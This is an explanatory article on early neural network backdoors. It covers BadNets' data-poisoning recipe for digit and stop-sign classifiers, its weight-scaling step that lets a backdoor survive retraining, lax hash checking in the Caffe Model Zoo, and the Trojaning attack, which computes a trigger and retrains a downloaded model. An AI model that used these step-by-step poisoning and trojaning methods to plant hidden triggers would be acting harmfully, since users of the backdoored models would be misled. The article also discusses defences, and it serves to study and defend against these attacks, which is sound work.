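# BadNets, trojaning and model replacement: early neural network backdoors and the access they assumed

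## Neural network backdoors and the kinds of access an attacker can have

A neural network backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine learning model that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose. On all other inputs, the model does what its user expects. The feature, called the trigger, can be a sticker, a pattern of pixels, a word, or almost anything else the model can detect. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the best-known example, a traffic-sign classifier that mistakes stop signs for speed-limit signs when they have a yellow Post-it note on them.

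*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of neural network backdoors back to 2013, but dates the rapid growth of research to 2017, the year of *BadNets*. To insert a backdoor, an attacker must be able to change the training data, the training itself, the code, or the finished model before it reaches the user. Researchers disagree about how often a real attacker could do that. Much of the disagreement is about who the attacker is, since a company that trains models for others can change nearly everything about them, while a stranger can change very little.

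### One small classifier

The simplest network in *BadNets* reads handwritten digits. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image, and its output is ten probabilities, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network labels the image with the most probable digit. Four layers turn the image into these probabilities. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights determine what the network computes, and even this small network has about 280,000 of them, going by the layer sizes that Gu and colleagues give. A person can learn almost nothing from reading the weights about what the network will do with a given image, which is one reason backdoors are hard to spot.

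Training sets the weights. The developer collects training data, in this case labeled images of digits, and picks a loss function, which measures the gap between the network's output and the correct label as a single number. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 yields a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 yields a loss of about 4.6. The training program computes the loss on a batch of images, works out which direction of change in each weight would lower it, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats. In symbols, it looks for the weights Θ that minimize the sum of L(F(x; Θ), z) over all training images x with labels z.

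This procedure does not check whether the labels are correct. Suppose a few thousand of the training images have a bright pixel in the bottom right corner and are all labeled 7, whatever digit they show. Weights that link the pixel to the label 7 then give a lower loss than weights that ignore it, so training tends to produce them. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. It is the usual way to make a backdoor, though not the only one.

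Before using the network, the developer tests it on a validation set of labeled images that were not used in training. The version of the digit network without a backdoor gets 99.5% of these images right. Instead of training a network from scratch, many developers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a new task or new data. To read letters, for example, a developer could keep the early layers of the digit network, replace the last layer with one that has 26 outputs, and train the result on a modest number of letters. This saves data and computing time, but the new model then contains weights that came from someone the developer doesn't know.

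### What makes a model backdoored

Let f be a model that someone trained honestly and g the model that the attacker has tampered with. Let T be the operation that adds the trigger to an input, for instance by turning on the pixel in the corner, and let t be the target label, the output the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Then g has a backdoor if three things hold for ordinary inputs x:

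- g(x) = f(x)
- g(T(x)) = t
- f(T(x)) = f(x)

This is close to how Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, summarise the early attacks on image classifiers. The last line requires that the trigger not change the honest model's output. Without this requirement, a smudge that would make any classifier fail could count as a trigger. Gu and colleagues use a somewhat wider definition, in which the attacker may aim for any wrong answer on triggered inputs.

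Real networks do not satisfy exact equations, so a usable definition needs some tolerance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, allow f and g to differ on at most a small share ε of inputs, but require them to differ on the trigger, which in their version is a single input drawn at random. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, allow some tolerance in the trigger's effect, requiring only that adding it produce the target label with probability close to 1. They also require that the trigger change the input only slightly, which suits easily visible triggers, such as a Post-it note, less well than others.

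Christiano and colleagues let the attacker modify the model in any way, and their definition does not mention training data. It usefully separates what the model does from how the attacker changed it. Two copies of the digit network could have identical weights, and therefore the same backdoor, even if one attacker had slipped images into a public dataset and the other had edited the weights directly. The attacker's method belongs in the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

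Two figures measure how well an attack has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that yield the output the attacker wants. Both are needed. A digit classifier that answers 7 to everything has an attack success rate of 100% for the target label 7, but its clean accuracy is about 10%, and no user would accept it. An untouched network has excellent clean accuracy but no backdoor. Clean accuracy should also be compared with that of a model without a backdoor, because 90% may be normal for one task and suspiciously low for another.

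Test images that already belong to the attacker's target class can also inflate the attack success rate. If the target is 7 and a tenth of the test images show a 7, a network without a backdoor will label nearly all of those as 7 with or without the trigger, and the attack will seem to succeed about 10% of the time. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) therefore measures success only on triggered images from the other classes.

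Gu and colleagues tested backdoors in a digit-recognition network, using one bright pixel as the trigger. The backdoored versions had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without the backdoor, and they failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A user with a validation set sees only the clean result, because the validation images don't contain the trigger. Later definitions keep both requirements, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still requires a high attack success rate and preserved performance on clean data. These requirements also distinguish backdoors from older kinds of poisoning, which, as Gao and colleagues point out, aimed to lower a model's accuracy in general and so could be noticed in testing.

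Backdoors are easily confused with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make an unmodified model misclassify them. Gu and colleagues liken such inputs to "bugs in non-malicious models". Christiano and colleagues distinguish the two by what the attacker has to find, which is a similar input for an adversarial example and a model with similar outputs for a backdoor.

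An attacker who uses an adversarial example must compute it, usually afresh for each input, from the model's weights or from many queries to it. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the trigger in advance and can pick one that still works in bad lighting and at odd angles, but first needs enough access to alter the model. Universal adversarial perturbations, single patterns that fool an unmodified model on many different inputs, narrow this difference, so it is fair to ask what an attacker gains from the extra access.

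### From data to deployment

An attacker's access to a model depends on the stage at which they encounter it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the capabilities attackers may have and treats control separately from knowledge. An attacker can have much of one without much of the other. Reading a model's weights helps an attacker compute adversarial examples but doesn't change the model, and someone can add a few examples to a training set without seeing the rest of it.

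At the first stage, data collection, an attacker can write some of the training examples and perhaps their labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the images and someone else labels them correctly, which makes the attack harder. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) sets out the typical limits, under which the attacker can manipulate a fraction of the samples but not the training process or the final model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that an attacker cannot do even this when the developer generates the data internally, for example with secure cameras.

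The code that trains the model often comes from outside too. Developers build on public libraries, which depend on other packages. An attacker who writes some of this code may plant a backdoor by changing how the training program computes the loss, without touching the dataset. This is called code poisoning. The attacker sees neither the data nor the finished weights. Gao and colleagues consider this the weakest access assumption of any they review, and the one that could affect the most victims.

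An attacker who controls training can do far more. They can add examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write the final weights by hand, and BadNets allows its attacker all of this. The attacker still has no access to the user's private validation set and cannot change the network's structure if the user has specified it. Federated learning divides control of training among many participants, who train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Each participant can read the shared model and contribute to the next version. In model replacement, one participant scales up an update until it overrides the others.

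An attacker who can read and write a trained model's weights during distribution can insert a backdoor, which is called trojaning, and pass on the altered copy. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) lists this route alongside poisoned data and a manipulated training process. The attacker usually has no control over the model after delivery. *BaDExpert* (2023), for example, assumes that the attacker supplies a backdoored model but cannot control how the victim processes or deploys it.

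At deployment, the attacker usually needs a way to present the trigger to the model, such as a sticker on a road sign or an ordinary account with an online service. NIST slightly overstates the access required when it says that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature to require control over both training data and test data. NIST itself lists control of the source code as another way to plant a backdoor, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe triggers that appear without the attacker's help, such as a certain name that other people will write in reviews unprompted. An attacker who can write to the memory of the machine running the model can also alter the weights there, after all inspections of the model file are finished.

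### Access by role and access by break-in

Gu and colleagues use the term "model supply chain", by analogy with physical goods, for the process by which users find, download and retrain pretrained models. More broadly, the term covers all the suppliers of data, code, pretrained models and computing through whom a model reaches its user. Each supplier's work gives them some access that an outsider would have to steal.

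| Stage | Who has write access by role | What an outsider would have to break into |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Curators, crowdworkers, people whose web pages end up in the dataset | The place where the data is stored |
| Code | Authors of libraries and contributors to them | A contributor's account or the system that builds the software |
| Training | The company that the user pays to train the model; in federated learning, each participant for a share | The machines that run the training |
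| Distribution | Whoever publishes the model | The publisher's account or the download site |
| Deployment | Any user, for inputs; the operator, for weights | The memory of the server |

The same technical ability can therefore be trivial or very hard to obtain, depending on the attacker. A company hired to train a model can write its weights as a routine part of the job. A stranger targeting a firm that trains its models in-house would need to carry out a serious intrusion, and an intruder with that much access might have simpler ways to do harm. The objection that an attack "needs access to the weights" is therefore incomplete without a description of the attacker.

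Access by role also depends on the user, who has to choose the attacker as a supplier. In the outsourcing case of *BadNets*, the user does not fully trust the trainer and rejects any model that falls short of an agreed accuracy. An attacker who publishes a model has to get people to download it. Abad and colleagues describe the equivalent for data, a poisoned dataset on a popular site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, which a victim likewise has to download.

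Some cases don't fit neatly into one column. Anyone may upload a model under their own name, but replacing the file under somebody else's name takes a break-in. A volunteer may propose a change to an open-source library, but whether it is accepted depends on how carefully a maintainer reads it. Gao and colleagues describe an attacker who may legitimately run a program on the same server as the victim but has no permission to write to the victim's memory, and so exploits a hardware fault to flip bits in the victim's weights.

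NIST considers poisoning attacks difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process, but the incidents it lists seem to have required less access than that. Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted doctored variants of a ransomware family so that the malware service VirusTotal would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from what they received, so people could add training data just by using them. NIST mentions no trigger in any of the three incidents, so its account leaves open whether anyone has used such access to plant a backdoor.

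## BadNets: the company that trains the model is the attacker

The attacker in *BadNets* is the company that the user hired to train the model, so it has from the start the control over training that NIST considers hard to get. Gu and colleagues had a practical reason to study this case. In 2017, training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors (GPUs), more than most businesses owned, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sold computing power for training. Two days before the submission deadline for the field's largest conference that year, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 GPUs rose to its maximum of $144 an hour. Dolan-Gavitt told the news site Quartz that the growth of outsourcing "kind of set off alarm bells for us", according to NYU's *Researchers Built an Invisible Backdoor to Hack AI’s Decisions* (2017).

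### What the user fixes and what the attacker can change

In the outsourced training scenario, the user sends the trainer a set of training data and a description of the network, which covers the number of layers, the size of each layer and the non-linear function. The trainer sends back weights, Θ′. The user then measures the network's accuracy A on a validation set that the trainer has never seen, and accepts the weights only if

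A(F(·; Θ′), D_valid) ≥ a*

The threshold a* may come from a contract, the user's knowledge of the task, or a simpler model the user trained in-house. A simpler model will usually be less accurate than the network the user is paying for, so if it sets the threshold, a backdoored network can lose some accuracy and still meet it.

The attacker therefore has to meet the accuracy threshold and use the fixed architecture, but can change anything else, including the training images, their labels and the weights. Gu and colleagues mostly poisoned the training data, but their threat model permits much more, and one of their best-known results depends on those wider powers. They justify these powers by noting that earlier poisoning research dealt with models that were cheap to train, which few people would have outsourced.

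Because the user specifies the architecture, the attacker can't simply add a second, smaller network alongside the original to detect the trigger, and a final layer to override the original's answer when the trigger appears. The user would notice the extra parts. The attacker instead has to find weights that make the user's own network classify ordinary inputs correctly and give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. The ordinary training procedure can produce such weights if the training data is poisoned.

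In the second scenario, the user downloads a pretrained model from an online repository and fine-tunes it for a related task, which the paper calls transfer learning. The attacker trained the original model but doesn't control the retraining or see the new data. For the attack to succeed, the retrained model must be accurate on the new task and the backdoor must still work. In a longer version of the paper from 2019, Gu and colleagues treat outsourced training as the special case in which the new task is the same as the old one and the user does no retraining, so the download scenario is harder for the attacker.

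### Poisoning the digit classifier

The digit experiments used MNIST, a public dataset with 60,000 training images, roughly 6,000 for each digit. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Their single-target attack was meant to make the network read one chosen digit as another when the trigger was present, and they ran it for all 90 possible pairs. In their all-to-all attack, the trigger was meant to make the network read every digit as the next one up.

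With the single pixel, the all-to-all goal and a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack goes like this:

1. Pick 6,000 of the 60,000 images at random, about 600 for each digit.
2. Copy each one and turn on the corner pixel in the copy.
3. Label each copy with the next digit, so that a 3 with the pixel gets the label 4.
4. Add the copies to the dataset, which now has 66,000 images. The originals stay in it with their correct labels.
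5. Train the user's network on all 66,000.

Training on this data then produces the backdoor. Among the images that show a 3, about 6,000 are originals with a dark corner and the label 3, and about 600 are copies with a bright corner and the label 4. If a network ignores the corner, the best single output it can give for every 3 is a probability of 10/11 for the label 3 and 1/11 for the label 4. The logarithmic loss is then about 0.10 on each original and 2.4 on each copy, or 0.30 on average. A network that uses the corner pixel can bring both losses close to zero, so training favors it. The correctly labeled originals matter as much as the copies because they keep the network accurate whenever the corner is dark.

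The 10% figure is slightly ambiguous because 6,000 copies would be 10% of the original 60,000 images but 9.1% of the enlarged set. The percentages probably refer to the enlarged set, since the 2019 version shows results for 10%, 33% and 50%. Copying half the images would make the copies exactly a third of the enlarged set, and copying all of them would make the copies half. If so, the 10% attack used about 6,700 copies.

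The all-to-all attack is harder to learn than the single-target attacks because the network must still recognize the digit, then give the label after it. Its average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on ordinary ones, close to the 0.50% error on ordinary images of the network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the first layer, small grids of weights that respond to local patterns, seemed to serve only to detect the trigger.

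In some runs, training did not converge until the researchers changed the step size or the number of images in each batch, which an attacker who could only add images to someone else's dataset could not have done. Adding more poisoned copies made the backdoor more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. The smallest share they reported was 10%, and later attacks needed far fewer poisoned examples. The amount hardly matters when the trainer is the attacker, because the user sends 60,000 clean images and never sees the 66,000 used in training.

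### Why the validation test misses the backdoor

A validation set measures average accuracy on the kind of input it was drawn from. Collecting more images from the same source would not expose the backdoor, because the bottom right corner is dark in every unmodified MNIST image, as Gu and colleagues checked. Even if ten images in a validation set of 10,000 happened to have the bright pixel, and the network got all ten wrong, the measured accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, which is within the range by which the single-target networks differed from the network trained without a backdoor.

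*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can easily test the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But Snoogle may have built it to approve any application after a tiny change, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, and could then sell the right digits to people who want loans. Snoogle therefore has a financial motive, which is harder to imagine in the case of stop signs.

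The user could try to search for the trigger. Testing each of the 784 pixels in a digit image is quick, but a black-and-white patch of four by four pixels can have 65,536 patterns in each of 625 positions, or about 41 million combinations. The user also has no reason to assume that the trigger is a patch of that size or shape.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some backdoors no efficient search can succeed. One construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. A user who can only query the honest and backdoored models cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. In another construction, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers, and even a user with the weights and the training data cannot tell whether the model has a backdoor. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the second covers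 only certain simple learning methods, not deep networks like those in *BadNets*.

Gu and colleagues' backdoors are much easier to find than that, at least for a user who looks inside the network. They suggested inspecting the parts that are never active during validation. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) turned this suggestion into a defense in *Fine-Pruning*. They ran clean images through a backdoored network, recorded how active each neuron in the last convolutional layer was, and deleted the least active neurons until clean accuracy had dropped by about four percentage points. This cut the attack success rate from 99% to 0% in a face recognition network and from 98% to 35% in a traffic-sign network. They also showed that an attacker could defeat this pruning by training the backdoor into neurons that clean images also activate.

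### Stop signs

The traffic-sign experiments used a larger network that finds the signs in a photograph from a car and then classifies each as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. The dataset had 8,612 photographs of US roads, with the position of each sign marked. Gu and colleagues chose three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They scaled the trigger to the size of the sign, pasted it onto copies of training images, and labeled the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They could not adjust for the angle of the sign, because the dataset didn't record it.

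| Network | Clean accuracy, stop signs | Clean accuracy, speed limits | Clean accuracy, average | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 89.7% | 88.3% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Yellow square | 87.8% | 82.9% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 88.4% | 76.3% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 89.9% | 84.7% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered stop signs. *BadNets* says in its introduction that clean accuracy fell by less than 1%. This is true for the yellow square and the flower, but with the bomb, average accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell in every backdoored network, by 12 points with the bomb. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that a targeted backdoor reduces accuracy most on its target class, and that a user could detect it this way. The acceptance test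 in *BadNets* sets a single threshold for overall accuracy, so it would miss this drop. A user who checked each class separately might have suspected the bomb version, but only if they knew that 88% accuracy on speed-limit signs was achievable.

To test the backdoor outside the dataset, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger added to images by software can also work as a physical object. But one photograph doesn't show how often the trigger would work from a moving car, at different distances and in different light, or what the car would then do.

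BadNets also trained networks to give any triggered sign a random wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%. The square also lowered the honestly trained network's accuracy, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so a small part of the drop comes from the square itself. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean signs by 3.6 points, more than most of the targeted attacks did.

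The researchers found no trigger filters in the first layer this time. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. The next attack was based on these neurons.

### Retraining on Swedish signs

In the download scenario, the victim adapts the backdoored US classifier to Swedish signs, which the researchers' dataset divides into five classes. The victim keeps the convolutional layers unchanged and trains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. Gu and colleagues modeled this on a common method, in which the early layers are general shape detectors and only the final layers are specific to the task.

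BadNets compared the result with an honest US network that had gone through the same retraining. The honest version got 72.7% of clean Swedish signs right, and 70.2% of those with the yellow square. The backdoored version got 74.9% of the clean signs right and 61.6% of the triggered ones. The backdoor survived the retraining, and its trigger neurons still responded to the yellow square, but the effect was modest. On triggered signs, the backdoored network was 8.6 percentage points less accurate than the honest one and still classified most of them correctly. The attacker could not choose which wrong answer the network gave, because the attack aimed only to lower accuracy.

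The abstract reports a larger effect, an average drop of 25% when the trigger is present, but this figure includes a further step. Before publishing the US network, the attacker multiplies the incoming weights of the three groups of trigger neurons by a factor k. (According to the 2019 version, the researchers multiplied the neurons' biases too.) When the trigger appears, these neurons then send much larger numbers to the victim's retrained layers. The victim doesn't retrain the convolutional layers, so the multiplied weights stay in place.

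| Swedish network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored, weights unchanged | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, k = 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoored, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The 25% is the difference between the honest network's 70.2% accuracy on triggered signs and the 45.1% of the version with k = 20. The paper reports a 3% drop in clean accuracy, but by its own numbers the drop is 4.4 points from the honest network and 6.6 from the backdoored network before the multiplication. A victim with an honest model for comparison might notice a gap of that size.

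Poisoned data produced about a third of the main reported effect, and editing the weights produced the rest. Someone who trains and publishes a model can do both. An attacker who had only poisoned a public collection of US traffic signs, from which an honest company then trained a classifier, could not have edited the weights and would have achieved only the 8.6 points.

The experiment also depended on a victim who leaves the convolutional layers untouched. *BadNets* did not test what happens when the victim keeps training all the layers, and research from the following months gave mixed results. In *Neural Trojans* (2017), which used handwritten digits, retraining on legitimate data cut the share of triggered inputs that set off the backdoor from over 99% to under 6%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 98% to 96%. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the traffic-sign attack, adding a triggered copy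 of every training image. When they fine-tuned the network on clean data for the same task, the attack success rate fell only from 99% to 92%. The same kind of fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a face recognition backdoor from 100% to 0%.

Liu and colleagues explain why fine-tuning failed on traffic signs. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, changing its incoming weights slightly doesn't change the loss on those images, so training doesn't adjust them. Fine-tuning therefore leaves the trigger neurons unchanged. Deleting the inactive neurons first and then fine-tuning, the combination that gives *Fine-Pruning* its name, reduced the attack's success rate on traffic signs to 29%. The attack counts any wrong answer as a success, which makes a high rate easier to reach.

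### The Caffe Model Zoo

The download scenario matters only if people download models from strangers and an attacker can get a bad model in front of them. Gu and colleagues argued for the first point by citing tutorials that recommend pretrained networks and a paper on reusing them that had over 1,300 citations. For the second, they examined the Caffe Model Zoo, a wiki page with links to 39 models that was then the most popular repository of pretrained models. Each entry usually led to a short description on GitHub, which gave the address of the weights on another server and, ideally, a hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the string. A user who recomputes it after the download can tell whether the file is the one the publisher described.

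The researchers noted that, without breaking into anything, an attacker could edit the wiki to add a backdoored model or to point an existing entry to the attacker's own description, with a matching hash. An attacker could also break into the server that held the weights, or replace the file in transit if the connection was unencrypted. In either case the hash would no longer match, but the researchers doubted that anyone would notice. They found 22 entries with no hash at all. One popular model, Network in Network, had a hash that didn't match the file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the problem. Caffe's own download script did check hashes, though.

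The 2019 version of the survey found much the same. The Zoo had grown to 44 models, 20 of the 27 descriptions lacked a hash, and Caffe's download script failed on 22 of them, which suggests that most people downloaded the files by hand. Keras, another popular framework, was supposed to check hashes automatically, but when the researchers replaced a correct hash with zeros, it loaded the model anyway because of a bug, which they reported. This version no longer mentions editing the wiki as a possible attack.

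This is good evidence that someone could have swapped a model without anyone noticing, but not that anyone did. Gu and colleagues report no backdoored model in the Zoo, and they suspected that the Network in Network author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. For outsourced training, they show only that many people paid for computing. A large cloud company would risk its whole business by tampering with customers' models. Liu and colleagues mention a less reassuring arrangement, a startup that proposed to let people rent out their GPUs to strangers.

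Gu and colleagues recommended that users get models from trusted sources over secure channels, and that repositories require digital signatures, which prove who published a file. These measures stop an outsider from replacing an honest publisher's model, but they don't help when the publisher or the hired trainer is the attacker, because the signature on the backdoored model will be genuine. For outsourced training, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss requiring the trainer to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly, using random numbers it did not choose. Producing the proof would take the trainer considerably more work than the training. The remedy would also suit only users who supply the data and the architecture themselves, like the one in *BadNets*, and not those who hire a company for its expertise.

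## The Trojaning Attack: altering a downloaded model without its training data

The attacker in *BadNets* trains the model and so has its training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Yingqi Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), the attacker instead starts from a published model that someone else trained. This attacker can read and change every weight but has none of the model's training or test data. Anyone who downloads a model is in the same position if its publisher withholds the data, as many do for privacy or copyright reasons.

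In the paper's example, a company publishes a network for self-driving cars. An attacker downloads it, changes the weights so that the car makes a U-turn whenever there is a certain sign by the road, and publishes the altered copy. The copy has the same structure as the original and drives normally when the sign is absent.

Adding a backdoor is harder without the original training data. In *BadNets*, the correctly labeled training images kept the digit classifier accurate on clean images. If an attacker retrains a downloaded face network only on photographs with a trigger, all labeled as one person, nothing in that retraining preserves the network's ability to recognize anyone else. Liu and colleagues therefore compute substitutes for the training images from the model. They also compute the trigger from the model, so that a short retraining is enough to connect it to the target label.

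### Computing the trigger

The main test case was VGG-Face, a public network that recognizes 2,622 people. The attacker first picks a mask M, which is 1 for pixels the trigger will fill and 0 for the rest. The filled area might be a square in one corner or the outline of the Apple logo. The attacker then picks a layer and, within it, the neuron t most strongly connected to the previous layer, meaning the one whose incoming weights have the largest sum of absolute values, Σ_j |W(j,t)|.

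The next step is to find pixel values that excite this neuron. The attacker fills the mask with random values, sets all other pixels to 0, and runs this image x through the network as far as the chosen layer. If f_n(x) is the neuron's output and v is a high value that the attacker would like it to reach, the cost is

cost(x) = (v − f_n(x))²

With several neurons, the attacker adds up their costs. The attacker then works out how each pixel affects the cost and moves the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers it:

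x ← x − η · (M ∘ ∂cost/∂x)

Here η is the step size and ∘ multiplies the two grids element by element, so everything outside the mask stays at 0. The attacker repeats this until the loss is low enough or a fixed number of steps has passed. The weights stay fixed and only the image changes, the reverse of ordinary training. The final contents of the mask are the trigger. The neuron doesn't have to reach v. In one example, the researchers aimed for 100 but raised the neuron's value only from 0.1 to 10, which was enough.

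The choice of neuron seems to strongly affect how well the attack works. Liu and colleagues compared two neurons in one layer of the face network: neuron 81, selected by their rule, and neuron 11, picked at random. The procedure raised neuron 81's output from 0 to 107 but left neuron 11's at 0. After the rest of the attack, the trigger for neuron 81 worked on 91.6% of images from the original dataset, compared with 47.4% for neuron 11. Clean accuracy was 71.7% with neuron 81 and 57.3% with neuron 11. A single random neuron is weak evidence for the rule, but the result fits the reasoning that the input has little influence on a weakly connected neuron.

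The attack worked best with neurons in the middle layers. A neuron near the input of a convolutional network responds to only a small part of the image, so most of the trigger has no effect on it. If the neuron is near the output, few layers remain after it for the attacker to retrain.

### Why the attacker can't use a Post-it note

The researchers would have preferred to let the attacker choose any trigger, because a real company logo looks more natural than a computed pattern. They tried this approach by stamping a logo on some of the original training images, looking for neurons that responded to it, and strengthening the connections from those neurons to the output. Accuracy on clean images fell to 65%, and the trigger worked only 64% of the time.

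Liu and colleagues explain that an arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly but none strongly. To turn these small effects into a strong signal, the attacker has to enlarge many weights that the network also needs for ordinary images. BadNets avoided this problem because its attacker trained all the layers on real data, and the network developed neurons that responded to the yellow square. Without the data, the attacker has to choose an existing neuron and find a pattern that excites it.

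The attacker still chooses the trigger's shape, position and transparency, but the computation that generates the trigger sets its colors. The resulting square of multicolored noise on a face is harder to pass off as innocent than a Post-it note on a stop sign, which looks like litter.

### A stand-in image for each person

In the second phase, the attacker makes an image for each person the network can recognize. The method is much the same as in the first phase, but the attacker can change the whole image and targets the output neuron for that person. The loss is (1 − F_n(x))², where F_n(x) is the probability the network gives to person n for image x. For faces, the attacker starts from an average of many photographs from an unrelated public dataset, which gives a lower initial loss than random noise would.

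Images made this way are full of specks, and the network might learn the specks as features during retraining. After each step, the attacker therefore replaces the image x with a smoother image y that minimizes

½ Σ (x_n − y_n)² + λ · V(y)

The first term keeps y close to x. V(y) adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. In the paper's test, smoothing raised the attacked model's accuracy on clean inputs from 69.7% to 71.4%.

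Liu and colleagues call this reverse engineering the training data, which overstates the result. The network confidently gives the stand-in face the right name, but the face usually looks nothing like the person. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) distinguishes exact recovery of a dataset from approximations that still reveal what sort of data it held, such as new pictures of cats and dogs from a classifier trained on cats and dogs. The stand-in faces barely qualify as approximations, because the attacker supplied the average face they were made from.

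Newer methods do recover actual training images, but from small networks or with extra information. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (2025), the recovered images look identical to the originals, but the network had two layers and 100 training images, and the method also uses the last layer's values from before training. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) uses the change in the weights during training, which someone who downloads only the finished model doesn't know. The attacker in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) is closer to the one here. This attacker knows the structure and final weights of a two-class network, but not the training examples or how many there were, and searches for a set of examples that satisfies equations the real training set must also satisfy.

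Trojaning does not require this precision. A stand-in only has to work as well as a real photograph in retraining, and Liu and colleagues report that networks trained on the stand-ins and on the original data had comparable accuracy. Later attackers may not even need stand-ins. *A Practical Trigger-Free Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2024) notes that most attacks still assume access to the original training data. The attack it describes preserves the model's ordinary behavior with knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs.

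### Retraining the later layers

The attacker now builds a new training set from the trigger and the stand-ins. Each stand-in for a person B goes in twice, once unchanged with the label B, and once with the trigger added and the label of the target person A. With one stand-in per person, the set for VGG-Face has 5,244 images. The attacker then retrains the network on this set, starting from its existing weights and changing only the layers after the chosen neuron.

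This strengthens the connection from the chosen neuron to the output for A, so that the trigger produces the label A. Alone, that change would also make the network label many ordinary faces as A. Training on the stand-ins without the trigger prevents this by weakening other connections to A until the network labels those stand-ins correctly again.

### Results on five networks

The researchers attacked five networks. They tested each on its original dataset, which they used only for testing, and also tested all but the driving network on a similar external dataset. The driving network steers a car in a simulator, so its results are errors in steering angle instead of percentages.

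| Network | Layers | Neurons | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success, original data | Success, external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 38 | 15,241,852 | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 19 | 4,995,700 | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 19 | 1,002,347 | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 3 | 19,502 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
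| Driving | 7 | 67,297 | error 0.018 | error 0.018 | error 0.393 with the trigger | not tested |

The 95.5% success rate on the original images is a better measure of the attack than the 100% on the external face photographs, which are an easier test. The external photographs show people the network never learned. The unmodified network gives them arbitrary names at low confidence, so the trigger has little to override. Even the trigger for neuron 11, which didn't excite its neuron at all, worked on 99.7% of the external photographs.

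The face result also depends on the shape and size of the trigger. The figures in the table are for the Apple logo. With a square trigger, clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points and the attack success rate was 86.8%. A watermark spread across the whole image worked on only 59.1% of original images. A trigger that covered 10% of the image worked every time and did not reduce clean accuracy, but one that covered 4% reduced it by 22.8 points.

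The paper's main results probably list the wrong transparency for the face trigger. They give it as 70%, but in a separate test a trigger with that transparency worked on only 36.2% of original images, compared with 86.8% at 30% transparency and 98.8% with no transparency. In Liu and colleagues' published code, 0 means an opaque trigger and 1 means no trigger. The main experiment may well have used a trigger that was 70% opaque, or 30% transparent. If so, the attack is easier to notice than the paper suggests, because the 70% transparent trigger usually failed.

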